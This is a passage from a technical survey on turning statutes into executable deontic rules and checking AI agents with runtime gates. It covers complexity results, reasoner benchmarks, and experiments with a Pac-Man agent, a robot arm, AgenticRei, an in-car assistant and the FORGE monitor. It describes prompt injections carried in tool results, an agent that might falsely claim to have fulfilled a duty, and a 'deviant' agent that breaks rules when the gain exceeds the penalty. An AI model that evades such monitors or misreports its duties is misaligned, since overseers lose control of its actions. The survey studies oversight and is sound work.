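The main benefit is that the code is easier to update when the law changes. Suppose parliament amends section 2 of the Privacy Act so that the entity must destroy the data within a day. In the listing above, section 2 is linked only to `destroy` and `repair`, so the programmer knows to check those two. The DDL rule ⇒O ¬A ⊗ B combines sections 1 and 2, so someone has to work out which part to change. The temporal formula for weak compliance combines all three sections, so any amendment requires rechecking the whole formula.

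When a duty changes, the programmer should keep the old version, because auditors still need it to assess earlier breaches. A LegalRuleML file can hold both versions, with an end date for the old one and a start date for the new one.

However, the links identify only the rules that come directly from the amended text. If parliament exempts small organisations from section 1, as in the earlier example of the clinic, the links point to the ban on collecting personal data but not to section 3, which the change also affects. To find such effects, the operator has to trace which rules use the conclusions of the changed rules and rerun the stored cases.

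An amendment may also contain rules that never appear in the main text of the statute, and a programmer who matches every rule to a section of that text would miss them. Korea changed its definition of small and medium-sized companies in 2015, but a transitional provision in an addendum at the end of the decree let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae found that rules without this provision matched 83% to 86% of the companies' disclosures for 2015 to 2017, and that adding it raised the match to between 89% and 90%.

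The addendum also has two plausible readings. After March 2018, companies that were still too large either received another three-year grace period or lost their status at once. The readings differ on 189 annual disclosures, 130 of which fit the stricter reading. Bae does not think this settles the question and found no court decision or official interpretation that does. In LegalRuleML, a programmer can link both readings to the addendum as `Alternatives`. If a later court decision changes which reading applies, nobody has to reconstruct that reading from old code.

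## How much computation a verdict needs

Once the rules are in executable form, an engine has to apply them while the agent waits. The time this takes depends on the logic, the number of rules and facts, and the question, since judging one call is far easier than proving that an agent can never break a rule.

### Worst cases compared

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the input in the worst case. A linear-time method takes about twice as long on twice the input. Four harder classes matter here:

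- NP-complete: a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.
- coNP-complete: a program can quickly check a counterexample, but proving that none exists may take exponential time, so that each added element can double the work.
- Second level of the polynomial hierarchy: one search of this kind contains another.
- PSPACE-complete: a moderate amount of memory is enough, but the time may be exponential.

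The table gives the worst case for each formalism discussed so far. It assumes rules without variables, which have their own cost.

| Formalism | Question | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible logic | What follows from the facts and rules? | linear |
| Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) | Which duties and permissions hold? | linear |
| Answer set programming | Does a conclusion hold in every acceptable set? | coNP-complete |
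| Input/output logic, simplest version | Does a duty follow? | coNP-complete |
| Reiter's default logic | Does a conclusion hold in every extension? | second level of the hierarchy |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL), finished log | Did the run satisfy the formula? | length of the log × length of the formula |
| LTL, satisfiability | Can any run satisfy the formula? | PSPACE-complete |
| Catala | What is the value of a variable? | one visit to each default term the program runs |

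Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* proved the first result in 2001 and contrasted it with default logic, whose complexity Georg Gottlob had analysed in 1992. Default logic can take a lot of computation because a set of defaults can have many extensions. Two defaults with opposite conclusions, like those about Greens and automobile clubs, give two extensions, so thirty unrelated pairs give 2³⁰, more than a billion. To refute a conclusion, a program has to find an extension that lacks it and confirm that the set it found is an extension, which requires consistency tests that are themselves searches. In defeasible logic, the two rules of each pair block each other, and the engine processes all sixty rules in a single pass.

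Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming whose solvers look for sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules. Finding such a set also requires a search, but checking a candidate is easy, so the problem is one level lower in complexity. If no exception in a program depends on itself, even indirectly, the program has only one such set, and a solver finds it quickly.

In the simplest version of input/output logic, a program tests for each norm whether its condition follows from the facts, and then tests whether the duty in question follows from the norms that apply. Each test is a problem of classical logic, which explains the coNP complexity. If all conditions and duties are single statements or their negations, the tests become trivial. The constraint that sets norms aside after a breach requires more computation because the program has to compare different selections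 of norms, which can make the problem as hard as default logic.

The computation a Catala program needs can grow exponentially with the depth of its nested scopes, because a scope can run another scope twice, as the program for Section 121 does for the two spouses. If ten scopes in a row each ran the next one twice, the eleventh would run 1,024 times. Statutes are rarely nested like this.

### Settling one statement at a time

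Maher's algorithm keeps a list of statements whose status it has just settled, and simplifies the rules accordingly. It starts with the facts, which hold, and with the statements that no fact or rule supports, which fail. It then repeats two operations:

- If a statement holds, the program strikes it from the premises of every rule. A rule with no premises left now supports its conclusion.
- If a statement fails, the program deletes every rule that has it as a premise. A conclusion with no rules left has no support.

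After each change, the program checks whether it can now settle the affected conclusion or its opposite, and adds any result to the list. It stops when the list is empty.

The complaints example from the section on priorities shows the procedure. Its rules are r₁: complaint ⇒ ¬mayClose; r₂: complaint, consent ⇒ mayClose; and r₃: complaint, misled ⇒ ¬mayClose. The priorities are r₂ > r₁ and r₃ > r₂. The facts are complaint and consent.

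1. The program strikes "complaint" from all three rules. r₁ now has no premises.
2. It strikes "consent" from r₂, which now has no premises either.
3. No fact or rule supports "misled", so that statement fails and the program deletes r₃.
4. r₁ and r₂ remain, and r₂ is stronger. The program concludes mayClose and rejects ¬mayClose.

The three rules contain five premises, and the program removed each one once. It never tried out the assumption that the customer might have been misled, and it never undid a step. If the rules are suitably linked in memory, each removal takes a fixed amount of time, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of symbols in the theory.

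Step 4 compares the two rules directly. Maher's original version first rewrites the theory to remove its priorities, replacing each rule with up to four rules and each priority with two rules. Three rules and two priorities can become 16 rules. The growth is still linear, but Maher reports that these rewritings considerably slowed the start of a computation. Governatori and colleagues avoid them by keeping track of which rules have lost to a stronger one.

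Their algorithm also covers obligations, permissions and the operator ⊗, and still runs in linear time. Consider the Privacy Act's rule ⇒O ¬A ⊗ B, which forbids collecting personal data and requires destroying the data if that ban is breached. If the facts include ¬A, meaning the entity collected nothing, the program begins by cutting the chain after ¬A, so B never becomes a duty. If the entity did collect data without a court order, the program derives the ban, removes ¬A from the chain and handles the remaining ⇒O B like any other rule. A duty that follows a breach therefore adds about as much computation as one more premise.

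Maher gives several reasons why the logic needs so little computation. A statement conflicts only with its own negation, so the rules that can oppose each other can be identified in advance. The priorities stay fixed during the computation. The logic also does not detect circular reasoning, and Maher expects a variant that does to take quadratic time, so that a theory ten times as large would take a hundred times as long. Team defeat adds no computation, because each rule contributes to the result individually and combinations of rules don't have to be compared.

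In exchange for this speed, defeasible logic misses some conclusions. It never reasons by cases, which is why, in the example of the two screening databases, it missed the duty to log.

### One action, one plan, every run

Claims that compliance checking is fast and claims that it is intractable often concern different problems. With DDL, a gate can check one action on given facts in a single pass through the rules. An operator may also want to check a whole plan before the agent starts, or prove that no run of a process can break the law.

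A fixed plan is still easy to check. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, describe each obligation by what triggers it, what fulfils it and when it ends. Their algorithm goes through the plan one step at a time with a list of the obligations in force. At each step it removes those that the agent has fulfilled, reports a violation if a deadline has passed or a maintenance duty has failed, and adds the obligations that the step triggers. The time is at most proportional to

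n × o × T

where n is the number of steps, o the number of obligations and T the time needed to evaluate one condition. For a plan of 50 steps and 200 obligations, n × o is 10,000, which is no burden for a computer.

A verdict becomes hard to compute when the plan leaves choices open. Suppose an agent has to read 12 files in any order, and confidentiality rules forbid opening certain files directly after certain others. There are 479,001,600 possible orders. Checking any one of them is quick, but finding a lawful one amounts to the Hamiltonian path problem, the problem of deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once. That problem is NP-complete.

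Colombo Tosatto and colleagues use the connection in the other direction, turning a Hamiltonian path problem into a compliance problem. They make each point of a network a task, let the tasks run in any order, and for every missing link add an obligation not to perform the second task straight after the first. A lawful order of the tasks exists exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian path. A fast method for finding a compliant run would therefore solve every Hamiltonian path problem quickly, so finding a compliant run is NP-complete as well.

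Deciding whether *every* run of a process complies is coNP-complete. A process with 30 yes-or-no choices has over a billion runs, and a single violation in any of them means the answer is no. The problem is this hard even with just one obligation that always applies, if its conditions can be complex formulas. Each choice then acts like a variable in the formula, and every run complies only if the formula is true for all values of the variables.

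Colombo Tosatto and colleagues obtained these results for a simplified problem, with no loops in the process and no duties that compensate for a breach. Adding such features cannot make the general problem easier. But a worst-case result is a poor guide to typical processes. In a later paper, *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues note that real process models are usually small enough to check by brute force. They worry more about settings with little computing power, such as blockchains.

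A language-model agent does not follow a process model, so nobody can list its runs in advance. A gate avoids this problem by checking only the next action, but it can then let the agent reach a point where it can no longer finish lawfully. In the example of the 12 files, the agent might lawfully open eight and then not be allowed to open any of the remaining four next. If the law requires it to read all 12, a breach is now unavoidable, even though the gate judged every call correctly. To prevent this, the gate would have to check before each call whether a lawful way to finish still exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

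LTL monitoring involves the same choice. Evaluating a formula on a finished log takes little computation, but a monitor that reports a violation as soon as no continuation can satisfy the formula has to check satisfiability, which is PSPACE-complete. A monitor that only rewrites the formula after each step can miss such a violation. Suppose someone has entered two contradictory rules, so that the formula is ◇report ∧ □¬report. No run can satisfy it, but each step without a report leaves the rewritten formula unchanged, so the verdict stays open.

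A programmer can do this work before deployment by converting the formula into an automaton, a table that gives the monitor's next state for each event. Each event then takes one lookup. In the worst case, the size of the table is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so this method suits short rules. Building a separate monitor for each norm is safer than building one for their conjunction, although separate monitors cannot reveal that two norms contradict each other.

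### What variables add

The linear result holds for rules about particular individuals, such as "if record 448c is a health record, agent 7 may not read it". But laws apply to any agent and any record, so the rules that express them need variables. Some engines, including SPINdle, accept only rules without variables, and another program must first write out every instance of each rule, a step called grounding.

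Maher's example has five rules about birds and names two birds, Ethel and Tweety. Four of the rules contain a variable, so each has two instances. The fifth names Ethel and has one instance, which makes nine in all. The single priority becomes four, because each instance of the stronger rule outranks each instance of the weaker one. Two of the four have no effect, because an instance about Ethel never contradicts one about Tweety.

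The numbers grow quickly for a company. Suppose a rule says that agent *x* may not send record *y* to recipient *z* without an approval. With 20 agents, 10,000 records and 50 recipients, it has

20 × 10,000 × 50 = 10,000,000

instances. In general, a rule with *v* variables that each range over *c* individuals has *c*ᵛ instances. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) accordingly gives two results for a defeasible logic designed for large data sets: linear for rules without variables, exponential for arbitrary ones. The exponent is the number of variables, so a long list of short rules is much less of a problem than one rule that relates eight things to each other.

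A gate can avoid most of this work. The proposed call names the agent, the record and the recipient, so the rule above has only one relevant instance. Grounding again takes a lot of computation if a premise refers to things the call does not name. For example, a rule might forbid sending a record if any earlier message to any affiliate of the recipient contained data about the same customer. The program then has to search the company's records, and a database index will probably matter more than the choice of logic. An audit has no proposed call to narrow the search, so it has to check every logged action.

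### Seven reasoners on one contract

*Compliance checking on first-order knowledge* (Robaldo et al., 2024) compares seven reasoning programs on the same eight norms, four of which override others. The norms come from a fictional contract for testing a product. The licensee may not evaluate the product without a licence or publish the results without approval. If it publishes them anyway, it must remove them to compensate for the breach. If someone has commissioned the evaluation, the licensee must publish the results.

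The researchers generated sets of random facts, each describing one situation to check, and ran the programs on an ordinary PC with a 1.8 GHz processor. The times are in seconds.

| Reasoner | Type | 10 situations | 30 situations | 50 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clingo | ASP | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| DLV2 | ASP | 0.055 | 0.034 | 0.055 |
| DLV | ASP with priorities | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.097 |
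| SHACL | rules for web data | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.148 |
| SPINdle | defeasible logic | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.187 |
| PROLEG | Prolog with exceptions | 0.398 | 0.631 | 1.374 |
| Arg2P | argumentation | 398 | 1,040 | 1,927 |

Arg2P (the Arg-tuProlog tool mentioned earlier) took 32 minutes for 50 situations because it builds a graph of all the arguments for and against each conclusion. Only Arg2P and PROLEG could explain their verdicts. An operator may need such an explanation to justify a refusal to a customer, but the gate could run a fast engine first and have a slower one produce the explanation afterwards.

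In a second test, Robaldo and colleagues kept the number of situations at ten and copied the norms up to 200 times under new names, for a maximum of 1,600 norms. At that maximum, SPINdle and PROLEG took more than 15 seconds. With 200 copies and 100 situations, SHACL took over 24 seconds. DLV2 scaled best with the number of facts and Clingo with the number of rules.

SPINdle was slower than the ASP solvers, although it is the only program in the table built on a logic with a linear worst case and the solvers are designed for NP-hard problems. One possible explanation is that the exceptions in this contract do not appear to depend on each other circularly, so the solvers had little searching to do. Another is that SPINdle received its rules already grounded. With 200 copies and ten situations, the eight norms alone have 16,000 instances, and SPINdle needs additional rules to detect each kind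 of violation. Its times would be longer still if they included the grounding. Linear growth also does not determine the time per rule, which depends on the implementation.

The test is a limited guide for gates. Its copied norms never interact, so it doesn't show how the programs handle 1,600 norms that override one another. Robaldo and colleagues were also interested in large batches of data, such as millions of financial transactions, whereas a gate usually judges one call at a time. For a single situation and a few dozen norms, most of these programs would probably be fast enough. The bigger risk is restarting the program and reloading the rules for every call.

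Robaldo has since worked on rules that run directly on data in RDF, a web standard that stores information as triples of subject, property and value. Most reasoners must first convert RDF data into their own format, which *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) calls impractical for very large data sets. Robaldo and Liga add that logics based on norms, such as input/output logic, need less computation than those based on possible worlds.

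*Deontic Logic Reified* presents the latest version of this work, a logic that Robaldo implements in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF. It handles exceptions through a superiority relation, as defeasible logic does, and adds the times at which norms apply. Robaldo tested it on Chapter II of the GDPR rather than on an invented contract. That chapter contains the principles of data processing and the grounds that make it lawful. The rules come from an earlier collection of 966 formulas for the whole GDPR, written in a form of input/output logic for which nobody ever built a reasoner.

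The new system was faster than the earlier SHACL program on these rules. This result doesn't show whether it is also faster than the ASP solvers, which had been faster than SHACL in most of the earlier tests. For a company whose records are already in RDF, not having to convert them could matter more than the difference in reasoning time.

### When a language can express too much

A more expressive language can follow the text of a law more closely, but beyond a certain point no program can guarantee a verdict. Maher notes that inference in full first-order defeasible logic, where variables can range over infinitely many things, is only recursively enumerable. This means that a program will eventually find a proof if one exists, but may search forever if none does.

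This is a serious problem for a gate that requires a proof of permission, because no unlawful call has such a proof. A time limit makes the gate usable, but a refusal then means either that the law forbids the call or that the program ran out of time. The log should record which, especially where refusing can itself be unlawful, as in the Bank Melli case.

*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) examines laws that software is meant to enforce. Its example is the EU rule on truck drivers' daily driving time, which a tachograph in the vehicle has to apply. The paper compares natural and formal language by five legal principles, without recommending either language. One of the principles is legal certainty, which requires that people can foresee the legal consequences of what they do. Natural language leaves gaps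 that programmers fill in different ways, even for a term as plain as "driving time". Formal language removes the ambiguity, but it is hard for non-experts to read and may not state the reasons for a decision.

Legal certainty is also an argument against formal languages that are too expressive. A rule can be precise and still violate this principle if no program can reliably determine whether someone has broken it. Limiting the language to a finite number of individuals and excluding general recursion removes the risk of an endless search. The restriction loses little, since a company has finitely many agents, records and customers. Some checks can still be slow, as the example of the 12 files shows.

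In such cases, rule writers can make use of the fact that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. A norm that says "there must still be a lawful order in which to read the remaining files" forces the gate to search for that order before every call. If the norm instead requires the agent to submit its intended order with the first call, the gate only has to check that order and then hold the agent to it. The agent has to do the search, and if it finds no lawful order, it will not have opened any files.

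## Experiments with agents checked by deontic rules

Few experiments have tested whether an agent controlled by a defeasible engine will keep to the law. The engine can return a verdict in milliseconds, but its speed does not show that the agent will comply. The agents in the earliest experiments were not language models. One played Pac-Man, and a later one pushed a cube with a simulated robot arm. In such simple settings, researchers know exactly what happened in each run, so they can trace a breach to the rules, the facts or the planner.

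### Pac-Man under a dietary law

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached a defeasible deontic logic (DDL) engine to a reinforcement learning agent, which learns which action brings the most reward in each situation. In Pac-Man, the agent moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids two ghosts. After it eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared", and it can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added the norm ⇒O ¬eatGhost, which by default forbids the agent to eat ghosts.

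The agent has no action called "eat", only four directions and "stop". Constitutive rules fill the gap. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could end up in the same cell. Before each move, the supervisor does the following:

1. It translates the positions in the maze into facts.
2. The reasoner SPINdle derives which moves the norms forbid.
3. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent takes the best of the rest.
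4. If the norms forbid every move, the supervisor picks a "lesser evil". It scores each move by the number of norms applied minus the number defeated, and offers those with the highest score.

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) reports larger tests of 1,000 games each. An agent that had learned to hunt ghosts won 90.7% of its games under supervision and ate about 43 ghosts in total. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average. In the log, the agent ate a ghost only when it had no lawful move left, usually because it stood in a corridor between two scared ghosts. The supervisor had approved every step into that corridor because it checked only one action at a time. The earlier example of the agent that had to read 12 files has the same weakness.

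The supervisor did better with duties that arise after a violation. Neufeld added a rule that Pac-Man must stand still if it eats a ghost, which has the same structure as Forrester's paradox. In a position where every move broke the ban, the supervisor then recommended "stop", without deriving a duty to eat the ghost. But the lesser-evil score depends on how someone divides the law into rules. To protect the blue ghost more than the orange one, Neufeld added a second ban on eating the blue ghost. By the same scoring, a ban that a legislature repeats in three sections would outweigh two different bans that it states once each.

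Another failure occurred without a forbidden move. In a version that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man and the ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost became scared after the check but before the game decided who ate whom. A gate that checks software actions faces the same risk if a customer withdraws consent after the gate approves an export but before the export happens.

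Neufeld tried to prevent such traps with rules against entering dangerous cells. When the rules put the power pellets off limits, the agent ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. When they closed whole regions that also contained food, it could not win at all. This was partly because the agent had learned to play without the supervisor. It kept preferring a blocked move, and sometimes its second choice was to stand still until a ghost caught it. Language-model agents that repeat a blocked call have a similar problem.

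Later work therefore brought the norms into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor's verdicts as a second training signal, and *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds a method that counts violations. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) expresses norms in a temporal logic and trains the agent to minimise penalties for breaking them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) continues this work with defeasible norms. Training can help an agent avoid traps, but it gives no guarantee, and Neufeld's dissertation recommends combining it with the runtime check.

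Researchers have also applied DDL to self-driving cars. In one project, they formalised overtaking rules from Queensland, Australia, and ran 40 experiments on eight traffic scenarios. The rules were meant for human drivers and contain vague expressions, so the researchers first had to decide what these meant for a car.

### A robot arm and a forbidden cell

The Pac-Man supervisor always has access to the ghosts' positions, but a robot has to infer such facts from a camera. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, by Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, examines how this need to infer facts affects legal reasoning.

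In their simulation, an arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The goal is always in the cell opposite the start, so the direct route crosses the centre, cell 4, which is normally off limits. A coloured sign changes what the law requires. The main rules are:

- R2: cube ⇒O ¬in_cell(4)
- R3: sign(red) ⇒O in_cell(4)
- R4: sign(green) ⇒P in_cell(4), with R4 > R2
- R5: sign(yellow) ⇒O in_yellow_cell
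- R9: P in_cell(4), P ¬in_cell(4) ⇒O ¬moving
- R10: cube ⇒O ¬in_cell(4) ⊗ exit_cell(4), with R4 > R10

The sign turns yellow early in the run, and the cube must then visit a yellow cell, as a person might show a pass at a checkpoint. If the cube has stayed out of the centre, the sign turns green and the cube may cross. Otherwise, the sign turns red. R2 and R3 then conflict and neither outranks the other, so R9 requires the cube to stand still. R10 adds a repair by requiring a cube that is in the centre unlawfully to leave.

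R9 would be risky to copy into another engine. Under a green sign, the cube may enter the centre but is not obliged to. By the usual definition of weak permission, it may therefore also stay out, so both premises of R9 hold and R9 should make the robot freeze. In the experiment the robot kept moving, so the engine must have used a narrower notion of permission.

Before each push, the planner considers sequences of up to three pushes. A neural network called a world model predicts the result of each push, and smaller networks, called probes, read the cube's position from the prediction. The DDL engine takes these readings as facts. Three agents use this setup and differ in how they treat a predicted violation. Each agent ran 400 times, on 50 variations of each of eight tasks. The last column gives the share of runs that complied with R2. Any part of the cube in the centre counts as a breach.

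| Agent | Treatment of a predicted violation | Reached the goal | Obeyed R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| realistic | ignores it | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| deviant | accepts it if the plan gains more than half a cell of progress | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| social | discards the action | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Measured against the full set of rules, the social agent abided by the law in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. The deviant agent, which breaks a rule when the benefit outweighs the penalty, broke R2 in more than half of its runs. The social agent reached its goal less often, mainly because an accidental touch of the centre could turn the sign red and stop the cube permanently.

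The social agent also responded to exceptions. When R2 forbade entering the centre, the agent did so in 7.4% of the decisions where it could have, compared with 53.5% when R4 permitted it.

In a separate test, the researchers inserted a new rule at the third step, requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. They also turned the sign white, which ended any permission to be in the centre. The cube was then in the centre in 152 of the 400 runs, and had been there lawfully in 112 of them. Under the repair duty, 114 of the 152 cubes left by the next step. R10 applies equally to a trespasser and to someone whose permit has just lapsed, so a real statute would probably need a transitional rule.

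### Where the robot's breaches came from

Waldner and colleagues also ran the social agent with exact positions from the simulator in place of the probes' readings. With the same rules and planner, abidance rose from 64.7% to 93%, so most of the breaches came from errors in those readings. The average error in the cube's predicted position was 3.1 cm, about a quarter of a cell, and in the worst 1% of pushes it exceeded a whole cell.

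A safety margin recovered much of the loss. When the planner treated the cube as 4 cm larger, abidance rose to 88.7% and the agent reached its goal more often. The margin cannot compensate for the largest errors, and Waldner and colleagues leave handling those to future work.

The errors also created duties that should not have applied. R10 required the social agent to leave the centre 129 times, but in 68 of these cases (53%) the cube was not there. The engine reasoned correctly from a false premise, so the agent had to repair a breach that had not happened. The abidance rate does not reflect these unnecessary repairs.

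A similar mistake could do more harm in an office. If an extractor wrongly reports that an agent collected personal data without a court order, the Privacy Act's rule ⇒O ¬A ⊗ B will require the agent to destroy data that the company holds lawfully. A repair that cannot be undone should therefore require stronger evidence than a refusal.

Even with perfect facts, someone has to decide what "in the centre" means. The law could refer to the midpoint of the cube or to any part of it, and it could apply during the whole push or only when the cube comes to rest. The researchers rescored the same runs for R2 under each reading:

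| Reading of "in the centre" | Realistic | Deviant | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| any part of the cube, at any time | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| any part, only at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| midpoint, at any time | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| midpoint, only at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |

The choice of reading changed the social agent's score by up to 32 points, more than perfect perception did. Since the researchers did not repeat the runs, the table does not show how the agent would behave if its planner aimed at a looser reading. Waldner and colleagues suggest publishing each rule with the measurement its drafters intended. This would also help with software, where "disclosing" a record could mean putting it in a shared folder or require that someone open it.

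The reasoning added little delay, taking 16.6 milliseconds per deontic decision compared with 12.5 seconds of planning per executed push. The log recorded the rule, the facts and the verdict, so the researchers could separate perception errors from reasoning errors. The experiment shows that DDL works in a control loop, but not that the task needs it. The researchers did not compare DDL with a simpler rule language, and a careful if/else program could probably handle one forbidden cell and a coloured sign.

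### AgenticRei and the engines companies already use

Joshi and colleagues make the case for a richer language with their prototype, AgenticRei. Its policies use Rei, a deontic policy language, and an engine called RDFox evaluates them. The argument rests on five example policies, and the first also works in ordinary engines:

1. Any agent may read a public document, and no agent may delete a user record.
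2. An agent may install software on a managed computer, but must notify the head of security.
3. No agent may export regulated data, unless it presents an approval from the compliance authority that the policy names.
4. No agent may read protected health information, which covers every type of record classified under that heading.
5. A payments agent may not make a high-value payment without approval from the treasury. An approved payment brings a duty to file a report within 15 days, unless the recipient is exempt.

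According to Joshi and colleagues, the other four mostly exceed what current production engines can express. They compare AgenticRei with three policy languages: XACML, an older standard for access control; Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent; and Amazon's Cedar. They object that Rego and Cedar have no construct for obligations, and that none of the three lets a policy writer state that one rule outranks another. Cedar, for example, always lets a prohibition defeat a permission. XACML does have obligations, but only as instructions to the software that enforces the verdict, and it does not follow them up.

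These objections are correct about the built-in features, but a programmer can get the same verdicts in other ways.

| Policy | How to emulate it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2: duty to notify | Rego can return a list of duties with the verdict, and XACML has a field for them; with Cedar, other software can look up the duty attached to the rule that applied | someone has to build the follow-up |
| 3: approved exports | write the exception into the ban: "forbid export unless approved" | each new exception means editing the ban |
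| 4: health records | store the classification as nested groups in Cedar or as a table that Rego searches | less inference than a full ontology allows |
| 5: payments | combine the methods above, with "not exempt" as a condition of the duty to report | the conditions multiply, and the priorities disappear into them |

Joshi and colleagues partly concede this by describing two workarounds, chaining separate rules by hand for duties and listing every type of record for classification. Their point about trusted issuers is weaker, because AgenticRei's policy contains the identifier of the compliance authority, and a Rego rule could check a verified credential against the same identifier.

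For a handful of policies, emulation is probably cheaper than adopting a new language. Separately stated priorities become more useful as exceptions accumulate.

A policy written in a richer language can still contain drafting errors. As printed, the payments policy permits only payments with treasury approval and refuses anything that no rule permits, so it would refuse an ordinary small payment. It also requires every approved payment to be reported, although the accompanying text limits that duty to payments above a threshold.

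The decision time of under 10 milliseconds comes from preliminary measurements on one computer, and most of that time went to communication between programs. Joshi and colleagues did not measure whether agents broke fewer rules or completed more tasks with AgenticRei, and did not time the other engines on the same policies. The prototype also simulates credential checks by comparing issuers' names, without verifying signatures.

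AgenticRei relies on the agent most when it handles duties. When it permits an installation, it registers the duty to notify, adds a text about the duty to the tool's result and starts tracking the deadline. The agent then has to send the notification, and AgenticRei raises an alarm if the deadline passes without one. AgenticRei could send a simple notification itself, and Joshi and colleagues are working on automating such duties where possible. They also propose accepting only a signed receipt as proof, so that an agent cannot discharge a duty just by claiming to have fulfilled it.

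AgenticRei's duties arise from permitted actions. None of the examples contains a duty that arises from a breach, such as the duty to destroy illegally collected data.

### An in-car assistant that computes what it still owes

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) presents AgentGuardUtil, a system that checks a voice assistant that controls a car's windows, heating and navigation. A language model first translates the manufacturer's written policy into rules. Some of these become executable and give the agent more than a reminder, because they include a condition that a program can test and a template for the tool call that the rule requires.

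One rule requires the assistant to close all windows more than 20% open whenever it turns on the air conditioning. Suppose the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, and the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning.

1. The proposed call activates the rule.
2. The program works out the state of the car after the proposed calls. The windows would stay as they are.
3. It finds two windows above 20% and no call that closes them.
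4. It returns two complete calls, one to close the driver's window and one to close the front passenger's.
5. The assistant adds them, the program repeats the calculation, and nothing is missing.

Because the program simulates the proposed calls, it also detects violations that those calls would cause. If the assistant proposed to open all the windows to 50% and turn on the air conditioning, the program would require it to close the windows. The check thus enforces duties that accompany an action before the agent acts, whereas AgenticRei follows up afterwards. This works only for duties that the agent can fulfil in the same turn.

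The researchers entered the system, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant, in a benchmark with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each. The system succeeded in 66.7% of attempts, compared with 60.0% for the organisers' baseline. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose only from 50.0% to 53.3%, a difference of one task. Each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, and each attempt used more than four times as many tokens.

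The results do not isolate the effect of the executable duties, because the system also has 25 other checks and a second language model as a critic. Bouchekir and colleagues point out that the checks do nothing when no compiled rule covers a task.

The system is also less strict than a legal gate should be. If one of the checks crashes, the program ignores it, whereas AgenticRei treats an internal error as a denial. After a fixed number of revisions and one last attempt to correct remaining errors, the program releases the assistant's draft without checking it again. That may be reasonable for a driver waiting for an answer, but it would be a poor way to approve a data export.

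### FORGE: fewer deontic features, more tests

FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* by Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, has no operators for obligation or repair. Its rules are in Datalog, a language from database research, and conclude "allow" or "deny". If both follow, "deny" wins, and if neither does, the operator's default applies. An exception therefore has to go into the ban, as in Cedar:

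`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a)`

FORGE's main strength is its record of which events may have influenced which others. Suppose an agent reads an untrusted document and a secret file, then tries to email someone outside the company. The rules mark an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event, and as secret if it depends on a secret one. The email gets both marks, so the monitor blocks it. An engine that checks only the recipient and the agent's role would miss these dependencies.

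Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on far more tasks than the deontic systems have been tested on. They used 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, each with three language models and four attempts. The agents already had the company's policy in their prompts. Adding FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE than without it.

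In another test, agents that assess the side effects of drugs needed a supervisor's approval before they queried a government database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none, because a blocked agent learned what was missing, obtained the approval and tried again. All 15 final answers were correct in both settings.

FORGE caused a larger drop in completed tasks in a benchmark where tool results contain malicious instructions. Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without FORGE, all of which received regular reminders of the user's request. FORGE's rules about the origin of data reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but they also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. The check is fast, with a median time below one millisecond in the customer-service tests.

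FORGE can enforce some duties by turning them into preconditions. For example, it blocks a programming agent from publishing code until security scans have covered every recent edit. Temporal monitors, such as *Soteria* (2026) and those of Kekatos and colleagues, enforce similar rules about the order of calls. A duty that must be carried out after the action, such as reporting a payment within 15 days, cannot be turned into a precondition. Palumbo and colleagues list time-bounded obligations as a future extension.

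### The systems against the requirements

The best evidence that runtime checks improve the conduct of language-model agents thus comes from systems with few deontic features. The systems that handle breach and repair have run mainly in games and simulations. None of the experiments involved norms from two legal systems. The table shows what was described or tested for each system, so a gap does not mean the underlying logic lacks the feature.

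| Requirement | Normative supervisor | Robot arm | AgenticRei | In-car assistant | FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | separate rules | separate rules | separate rules | conditions within a rule | conditions within a ban |
| Priorities | superiority relation | superiority relation | stated pairs of rules | none described | "deny" always wins |
| Breach and repair | fallback duties | repair with ⊗ | duties after permitted actions only | missing calls added before the action | none |
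| Permissions | can override bans | can override bans | can override bans; otherwise default-deny | none described | "allow" rules; default set by the operator |
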